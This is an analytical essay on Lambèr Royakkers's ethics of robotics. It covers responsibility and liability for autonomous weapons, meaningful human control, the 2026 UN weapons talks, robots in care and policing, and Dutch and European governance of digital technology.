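Royakkers and Olsthoorn admit that it may be unjust to blame the commander when a weapon malfunctions. In October 2007 a robotic gun in South Africa fired five hundred high-explosive rounds out of control, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. (A later passage in the chapter refers to this gun as a SWORDS, but that is a slip. The SWORDS incident that the chapter describes took place in April 2008 and consisted of unintended movements.)

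For such cases, the two authors consider holding designers and manufacturers liable. Developers know the technology best and are best placed to prevent harm, and the prospect of having to pay encourages them to do so. In Western countries, liability generally depends on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But no regulations specify what reasonable care means for a military robot, and in practice designers are rarely held responsible for accidents caused by poor design.

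To fill this gap, Royakkers and Olsthoorn propose the precautionary principle from environmental policy. It calls for protective measures when there are signs of a hazard, even if scientists cannot yet establish how serious it is. For armed robots, this would mean assessing the hazards before large-scale use and building in an emergency stop. Governments would decide how reliable a robot must be at discrimination and proportionality, and would license it only after thorough testing. An existing international safety standard for industrial robots could serve as a model. Royakkers and Olsthoorn also suggest, against Sparrow, that warning the buyer may not be enough, because supplying a robot that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is unacceptable even if its makers openly admit this.

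The two authors concede that tests cannot reproduce the confusion of battle. A robot that learns may also behave differently after a month in the field than it did when the authorities licensed it. A licence would have to restrict what the robot can learn after the test or require periodic retesting.

Whether these measures settle the South African case depends on why the gun failed. If the manufacturer used a part it knew was weak, it was negligent. If the army neglected maintenance, the army was at fault. But if everyone took reasonable care and the gun failed anyway, nobody was negligent. Strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays whether or not it was careless, would compensate the families without identifying a wrongdoer. The case also has little to do with autonomy, because the gun did not select those soldiers as targets. The same questions would arise if a truck's brakes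 had failed.

### The gaps that remain

The 2018 chapter concludes that assigning responsibility for learning robots is "still very well possible", and in the next sentence that responsibility gaps "cannot always be avoided". These statements are compatible if the first is about accountability and liability and the second is about blame. Unlike blame, accountability and liability can be arranged in advance. The chapter does not draw this distinction, but the 2015 book that Royakkers wrote with van de Poel and Zwart does.

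Gaps in blame also occur in peacetime. Simpson and Müller give the example of a bridge that collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years. If the engineers built it to a sensible standard, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Their other example is a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the patients who suffer them, but nobody is to blame as long as the drug meets that standard.

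Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of killer robots. The comparison is weakest on the distribution of risk. A villager in a war zone gains nothing from the robot overhead, unlike people who cross a bridge, and has no say in how reliable it is. Simpson and Müller recognise this problem, and for them the main question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly.

In a 2016 chapter reported by Royakkers and Olsthoorn, Müller concludes that possible responsibility gaps do not rule out autonomous weapons. He argues that people in civilian life expect only due care from one another, and that rare deaths for which nobody is responsible are a reason to regulate a technology to make such deaths rarer. Sparrow also tolerates rare cases, so the two positions are closer than they look. Much of their disagreement is about how often such deaths would occur, which will vary by weapon.

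Noorman and Johnson are less tolerant of robots for which no human can answer. Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote them as calling such robots "poorly designed sociotechnical systems", because the people who build and organise a system also decide who is responsible for what. This argument is convincing about tasks, since an army can always assign them. But dividing tasks carefully does not guarantee that someone is at fault whenever something goes wrong. Royakkers and Olsthoorn point out that it can even lead to the problem of many hands.

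### Can a program replace judgement?

Arkin hopes that robots will commit fewer violations than soldiers if programmers build the laws of war into them, as in his ethical governor. Royakkers rejects the underlying assumption that ethics can be reduced to rules a programmer could write down. He argued this with the philosopher Anya Topolski in 2014 and again in the chapter with Olsthoorn. Royakkers and Olsthoorn grant that many ethical situations can be reduced to rules, but they say that others call for judgement, and they regard the ability to act well in those as distinctly human.

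Arkin partly agrees. He accepts that some theories do not fit a strict code, such as virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do. He proposes leaving those theories out. Royakkers and Olsthoorn object that this would mean changing ethics to suit the technology.

Obeying the law of war requires judgement, which weakens a reply Arkin could make, that a robot soldier need not be virtuous as long as it obeys the law. Applying proportionality means weighing the destruction of an ammunition store against the lives of the people next door, and no formula converts one into the other. Applying discrimination means working out what people intend. In Technologist's *War without humans*, an interview that seems to date from 2016, Royakkers says that sensors may detect a man but cannot determine whether he is a civilian or a combatant. This matters most in wars against insurgents,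 who are often hard to recognise as fighters.

Still, the argument does not fully support the chapter's conclusion. Royakkers and Olsthoorn say that robots unable to understand complex social situations will "certainly" not make better ethical decisions than humans. Yet a robot without that understanding might kill fewer civilians than angry or frightened soldiers do. In the same interview, Royakkers mentions research on the war in Iraq that found twice as many abuses of civilians when soldiers felt anger and a desire for revenge after losing a comrade.

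The argument is also directed at written rules. A system that learns from examples can draw distinctions that no programmer could spell out, so it may cope better with cases that call for judgement. But it is also harder to predict, so the commander has less of the knowledge on which responsibility depends. A commander can more easily answer for a robot that follows fixed rules, but such a robot is more likely to meet a situation that its rules do not cover.

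### Meaningful human control

In 2015 more than twenty thousand researchers and others signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond *meaningful human control*. The phrase means that humans must keep real, not merely nominal, control over the use of force. Royakkers and Olsthoorn agree that such control could prevent responsibility gaps, but write that the term still lacks a satisfactory definition. On this point they cite the legal scholars Merel Ekelhof and Rebecca Crootof and do not make the argument themselves.

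Their own chapter shows why a definition is difficult. An operator in the loop may have only a few seconds and a single picture assembled by software, and so control very little. A commander who is out of the loop after the launch may have carefully chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit. Requiring a human at a particular point in the loop is therefore not enough.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account that avoids this problem. Like Royakkers, they start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control. They set two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under *tracing*, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what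 the system can do and know that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The tracing condition resembles the knowledge condition, and an officer who accepts responsibility in advance for a weapon she does not understand would not meet it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn's answer has no equivalent of the tracking condition. Sparrow's aircraft fails that condition if its commanders wanted it to spare soldiers who surrender, because it bombed them anyway. An officer's willingness to take the blame would not change that. The account leaves open how reliably a weapon must respond to such reasons, which a treaty would have to settle.

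### Weapons and rules in November 2026

Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces in some conflict zones have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not widely. No treaty specifically covers such weapons. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

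In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By half past three on the last night, "elaborate" had replaced it, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The states now have until 2028 to work out an instrument, but its legal status is unsettled. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement".

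During the same week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control and does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

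Bessent's formula would require little even if both governments kept to it. A general who launches a thousand autonomous drones is involved in the operation, and a single strike may not count as major. Under the formula, a human would still decide to deploy the weapon, which is roughly what Royakkers and Olsthoorn think is normally enough for responsibility, but a human would not have to decide whom to kill.

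Royakkers told Technologist that automated killing is "absurd", that humans should always take life-and-death decisions, and that the development of autonomous weapons should be limited. The 2018 chapter says that unclear responsibility is probably not a good reason to renounce such weapons, but that there may be many others. Royakkers gives one in the interview, that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, but it would no longer apply if machines learned to do so. To defend the claim that humans should always decide, he would need an argument that does not depend on how well machines perform. The chapter reports one by the philosopher Nikil Mukerji, who holds that only those capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices.

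## Which tasks people should leave to robots and digital systems

Royakkers's work on armed robots belongs to a wider study of which tasks people should hand over to machines. In 2011 and 2012 the Rathenau Institute investigated robots in the home, health care, traffic, the police and the army. Royakkers, van Est and Floortje Daemen published the results in Dutch in 2012, and Royakkers and van Est's *Just Ordinary Robots* (2016) is a heavily revised English version. Royakkers and van Est's article *A Literature Review on New Robotics* (2015) covers the same five areas. For each, they ask what robots can do, which ethical questions follow and what governments need to regulate.

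Many of the robots they found could do only one thing. At home, a machine could vacuum a floor or mow a lawn, but a laundry robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took 25 minutes to fold one towel. Most owners of robot vacuum cleaners rearranged their homes to suit the machine, for instance by hiding cables and moving furniture. In care, a Japanese robot helped nurses lift patients, and a French one let people living alone call a doctor by video. Cars could steer back into their lane, and Google and a group in Berlin were testing fully driverless ones. Police used robots for surveillance and to disarm explosives. The US military had 12,000 ground robots in Iraq by the end of 2008, most of them to deal with roadside bombs.

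The ethical questions vary with the task. Sensors that watch over people with dementia collect data on them, though they may not know the sensors are there. Drivers who rely on assistance systems get out of practice but may still have to take over in an emergency. Royakkers and van Est suggest that a state might test the car instead of the driver, and they want lawmakers to settle early who is liable when a car modified by a technology company hits something. They want safety standards for police drones, because a drone that fails above a festival could fall on the crowd. For care robots, they put more weight on training and on involving nurses and patients in the design from the start.

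### The principle of unnecessary risk

Some tasks kill the people who do them, which is the most direct reason to hand those tasks to robots. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser turned this reason into a principle, the *principle of unnecessary risk*. As Royakkers and van Est report it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to order a soldier to risk death if the task does not require it.
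2. If a robot can carry out the task, the task does not require a soldier to risk death.
3. A commander who has such a robot is therefore obliged to use it.

Premise 2 is true only if the robot does the job about as well as the soldier, and sometimes the robot may do better. A soldier searching a house has a fraction of a second to decide who is a fighter, while the operator of a robot can wait until somebody shoots at the machine. Keeping one side's forces safe can also help the other side. In the Kosovo war, NATO pilots stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid enemy fire, and from that height they mistook a convoy of refugees for Serbian tanks and bombed it. A drone could have flown lower and given its operator a better view.

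Royakkers and van Est then ask, without settling the matter, whether the principle extends to drivers and sex workers. They ask whether people are obliged to gradually replace human drivers with robots if robots cause far fewer serious accidents. They also ask whether, given the degrading conditions in much prostitution, people have a duty to replace sex workers with sex robots if these are a reasonable alternative.

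The principle is about orders, so as it stands it does not extend to driverless cars or sex robots. A commander who sends a soldier into danger risks someone else's life, but nobody orders a commuter to drive. A better reason for driverless cars is the danger to cyclists and pedestrians, who have no say in how well other people drive. The principle fits sex work even less. A woman forced into prostitution by traffickers has a right to her freedom now, whether or not anyone builds a robot. Someone who chose the work may want safer conditions, and a robot would take away her income. The hope that sex robots will reduce trafficking comes from David Levy, who wrote a book about love and sex with robots, but Royakkers and van Est note that research on the question is lacking.

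### What riskless war may cost

Even for soldiers, the principle applies to one mission at a time. In *Risks and Robots*, Olsthoorn and Royakkers ask how robots affect the number of missions. They take up Sparrow's suggestion that a country that can fight without risk has less to lose by going to war. They think that without drones, the American campaign in northern Pakistan would have been much smaller or would not have happened at all, if only because Pakistan would not have let manned aircraft in.

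The figures that Royakkers and van Est cite fit this suggestion. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted nine US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, which killed 100 people, nine of them civilians. For 2010, it counted 118 strikes and 800 dead, 46 of them civilians. By this count, the civilian share of the dead fell from 9 per cent to just under 6 per cent. But five times as many civilians died in 2010 as in the earlier four years together, because a more accurate weapon can still kill more civilians if its owner uses it more often.

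The counts are uncertain, though. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, estimated that drones killed more than 750 civilians in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013. Local authorities in Pakistan, whom Olsthoorn and Royakkers cite, claimed at least 687 by 2009. Both figures can be right only if few civilians died after 2009, when strikes were much more frequent, or if the true total is far above 750. The figures also don't show why the strikes increased. That part of the argument relies on the claim about manned aircraft, which is plausible, but Olsthoorn and Royakkers do not document it.

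An army that kills without risk to its own soldiers may also lose the support of local people. Time reported that people in Waziristan, a region of Pakistan where many of the strikes took place, saw drones as cowardly and dishonourable. Baitullah Mehsud, a commander of the Pakistani Taliban, claimed that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He was not a neutral source. Families would also presumably feel much the same about a relative killed by a manned bomber, so his claim is better evidence that killing civilians loses support than that killing without risk does.

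Another moral objection is to riskless killing itself. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some danger to themselves in trying to spare civilians, which a drone pilot in Nevada does not. But Olsthoorn and Royakkers concede in a note that sending ground troops just to prove good intentions would be pointless if it put both the soldiers and the villagers in more danger. That seems right, and it leaves the harm to civilians as the main objection to drones. A commander who applies Strawser's principle mission by mission can overlook much of that harm, because it comes from the number of missions.

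### Nonlethal weapons and the armed police robot

Olsthoorn and Royakkers call the development of nonlethal weapons the "reverse image" of the development of armed robots. A drone protects its user, while a nonlethal weapon is meant to spare the people on the other side. They observe that armed robots were developing considerably faster, and connect this with an older Western tendency to care more about one's own soldiers than about foreign civilians.

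A taser is less safe on a police robot than in the hands of an officer, who is usually close enough to restrain the suspect straight away. Royakkers and van Est mention American plans for a remotely operated robot with a taser, which the police could use for crowd control, among other tasks. Neil Davison, an expert on nonlethal weapons at the University of Bradford, pointed out that such a robot would have to give longer or repeated shocks until the police arrived, with a greater risk to the suspect's health.

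A police officer operating a robot from a distance does not have to fear for her life, so she can wait, talk, or let the suspect damage the robot. This is a reason to give the robot fewer weapons than an officer would carry, since self-defence no longer justifies using them, although the robot might still need one to protect a hostage. Royakkers and van Est want politicians to take a position on armed police robots by comparing them with alternatives that do not involve robots. The comparison should include how often the police would use force, because officers with a safe way to stun people may use it where they would previously have talked.

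### Dehumanisation and the tasks to keep

In a 2015 interview with Cursor, *Robotisation should not lead to dehumanization*, Royakkers says he expects the greatest danger to come from domestic robots, including care robots and sex robots. He is also seriously worried about an arms race with autonomous robots, but less so. He and van Est use "dehumanisation" for what happens when organisations rationalise a practice too far, making it more efficient and less dependent on people until the resulting system of people and machines works against human beings. This meaning is wider than seeing an enemy as less than human.

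Care, for example, has a functional side, such as washing and feeding, and a human side, such as a kind word or a good conversation. In the interview, Royakkers asks whether a nursing home that gives the washing to robots will let nurses spend more time talking or dismiss the nurses. The two sides are hard to separate, because much of the talking happens during the washing.

Some patients, however, would rather have a machine than a stranger help them use the toilet. Royakkers and van Est accept this, and think the more control a patient has over the robot, the less likely she is to feel like an object. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow reject care robots for old people altogether as a sign of deep disrespect. That seems too strong when a patient chose the machine, but about right when she was given it because it was cheaper and now has nobody to talk to.

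At the end of their review, Royakkers and van Est claim that people should keep some tasks even if robots could do them better. Every day in Ypres, Belgium, someone plays the Last Post in memory of the victims of the First World War. One robot plays the trumpet very well, but Royakkers and van Est would find it disgraceful to give it this job. They also think people should raise children themselves, even if robots one day became better at it. Their reasons are personal responsibility and the right to make one's own decisions and mistakes.

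These reasons are too broad, because they also apply to driving. Drivers make their own decisions and mistakes, and many see the car as an icon of freedom. Yet Royakkers and van Est suggest that the European Commission could require speed limiters that drivers cannot override, and they call this an effective measure.

Better reasons support the two examples. The ceremony at Ypres exists so that living people give some of their time to the dead. A robot with perfect tone would not do this better, because it would not be remembering anyone. Similarly, a child needs particular people to care about her. A robot might give her better meals and lessons, but not her parents' attention. Driving is different, because passengers who want to arrive and pedestrians who want to stay alive lose nothing if no human is driving.

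The tasks also differ in who suffers from mistakes. A wrong note at Ypres hurts nobody, while a bad driver can kill strangers. A parent's mistakes mainly hurt the child, so the parent's right to make them has limits, and courts already remove children from parents who neglect them. If robots were much better at raising children, the case for leaving it to people would be weaker than Royakkers and van Est allow. That case would also be stronger for comforting a child than for teaching her arithmetic.

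*Just Ordinary Robots* advises against automating decisions about life and death, according to the summary in Kool, Timmer and colleagues' *Urgent Upgrade* (2017), a later Rathenau report that Royakkers co-wrote. In war, that advice needs a better defence than the right to make one's own mistakes, because mistakes about whom to kill harm other people, as driving mistakes do.

### Two forecasts

Royakkers and van Est had good reason to be wary of predictions. In 1964 the engineer Meredith Thring expected a robot to take over most housework by about 1984. In 1940 the designer Norman Bel Geddes wrote that the cars of 1960 would correct their drivers' mistakes. Royakkers and van Est thought that fully driverless cars would not be realistic before 2020, would work by around 2030, and would probably start as taxis ordered by phone.

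In late 2026 this forecast looks accurate. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, while most cars that people buy still need an attentive driver. The two authors also thought driverless cars would likely be common by 2030, which is less certain.

They were too sceptical in their other forecast. They highly doubted that machines capable of social behaviour and moral decision making would be possible within a few decades, and they expected it to take decades before a robot could hold a high-level conversation, recognise feelings and simulate a personality. Language models can do much of this after little more than ten years, though usually without a body. They can also discuss a moral dilemma in detail and reach a reasoned verdict that nobody programmed. This doesn't settle how reliably they act on such verdicts, or whether a machine can bear responsibility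 for what it decides.

This weakens the authors' doubt that military robots would soon have the empathy and common sense needed to follow the law of war. It does not affect the argument about the Last Post, because that argument does not depend on what machines can do.

Progress has made Royakkers's worry about artificial companions more urgent. In the Cursor interview he imagined well-read robots that never really disagree, and feared that people would choose their convenient company and lose some of their social skills. The 2015 review cites Dylan Evans, who argues that people lose interest in a completely devoted friend, which is a reason to doubt that they would choose such robots. There was too little research at the time to tell who was right.

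### From robots to the digital society

In September 2014 the Dutch Senate passed a motion on whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitisation. Kool, Timmer, Royakkers and van Est wrote *Urgent Upgrade* in response. It covers eight groups of technologies:

- robotics
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects connected to the internet
- biometrics, which identifies people by their bodies
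- persuasive technology, which tries to change behaviour
- digital platforms
- virtual and augmented reality
- artificial intelligence
- big data and algorithms

Together these technologies create a loop of measuring, analysing and intervening. A smart thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, analyses what the occupants prefer and adjusts the heating. This kind of loop can take over a decision without anyone noticing, whereas people can usually see when a robot takes over a task.

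Kool and colleagues list seven public values under pressure: privacy, autonomy, security, control over technology, human dignity, equal treatment and the balance of power. One of their examples is software that the police use to decide which districts need extra officers. The police then record more offences in those districts simply because more officers are there, and the software predicts more crime in the same districts.

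In 2018 the same four authors published a journal article on these values, with Royakkers as first author. They reviewed the literature on six technologies and treated artificial intelligence and big data as part of all six. They use the term *technological paternalism* for cases like a smart fridge that orders low-fat cheese instead of its owner's favourite because a sensor has found that her cholesterol is too high. They also apply the idea of the loop to civilian systems that make medical diagnoses or decide how fast a car should go.

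To find gaps in oversight, Kool and colleagues recorded which issues Dutch scientists, human rights bodies, campaign groups, advisory councils, ministries, parliament and regulators had taken up by October 2016, and what each had done about them. Scientists and advisers had raised nearly all the issues, but ministries and regulators had acted mainly on privacy and security. Autonomy, human dignity and control over technology had received much less attention. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, was the contact point for discrimination, but its strategic plan did not mention how technology affects human rights.

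This method measures attention rather than protection. A general ban on discrimination also covers biased programs, and Kool and colleagues agree that existing rules are sometimes enough. Still, a regulator that has never considered algorithms is unlikely to look for biased ones.

Kool and colleagues advised the Senate that a committee could not close the gaps, and that everyone else might wait for it to solve the problems. They recommended five other measures: a working group across ministries, stronger regulators that agree on who does what, an agreement on the duties of companies and others, a national debate, and regular debates in parliament. In effect, they applied the idea of active responsibility from Royakkers's textbook with van de Poel to a whole country. A year later, *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018) found that the Netherlands had become more aware of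 the problem but that government and companies still needed to take more specific action.

European law has since filled some of the gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made by a computer alone. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act of the same year requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create for fundamental rights. The AI Act of 2024 bans some manipulative systems and most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

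A 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. The 2018 article had described how Uber could remove drivers whose average rating fell below 4.6 stars. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Another gap is that the AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. EU law also sets no minimum amount of human contact for patients, although Royakkers and van Est asked in 2015 how many minutes of contact a day a patient should be entitled to.

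### Technological citizenship

One of the gaps identified in *Urgent Upgrade* was that the public had little knowledge of new technology and little say in it. Royakkers's later work addresses this problem through the concept of *technological citizenship*. Rathenau Instituut's *Technologisch burgerschap* (2025), following van Est, defines it as the ability to understand and use the opportunities of technology, and the knowledge and resilience to deal with its risks. In *Urgent Upgrade*, it also includes taking part in democratic decisions about new technology.

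Royakkers led a research project on the subject with Anne Marte Gardenier from 2020 to 2024, according to Eindhoven University of Technology. He co-wrote *Technological Citizenship in Times of Digitization*, which describes what citizens can do in private, social and public life. The paper draws on liberal theories of citizenship, which emphasise individual rights; communitarian theories, which emphasise ties within a community; and republican theories, which emphasise taking part in politics.

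Gardenier's dissertation, defended in April 2025, includes case studies of volunteer hackers and of nurses who help develop technology (summarized in 4TU.Federation's *Technological Citizenship*, 2025). A nurse who helps design a lifting robot may know what calms a frightened patient during the lift, which an engineer might never think to ask. Gardenier's *From Criminal to Crucial Participation* (2025) treats the hackers' cybersecurity work as a form of uninvited participation. The Rathenau Institute is also studying how young people become technological citizens and how to tell whether they are doing so, in a project that runs until the end of 2026 (EPTA's *Technological Citizenship*).

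Technological citizenship can ask too much of people. The 2018 article mentions a Samsung smart television with a 46-page privacy policy, and few people could read one that long for every appliance they own. If people are expected to protect themselves, companies have less reason to make their products safe and easy to understand. Some people cannot take on this role. A person with dementia cannot judge what the sensors in her home record, so someone else has to do it for her.
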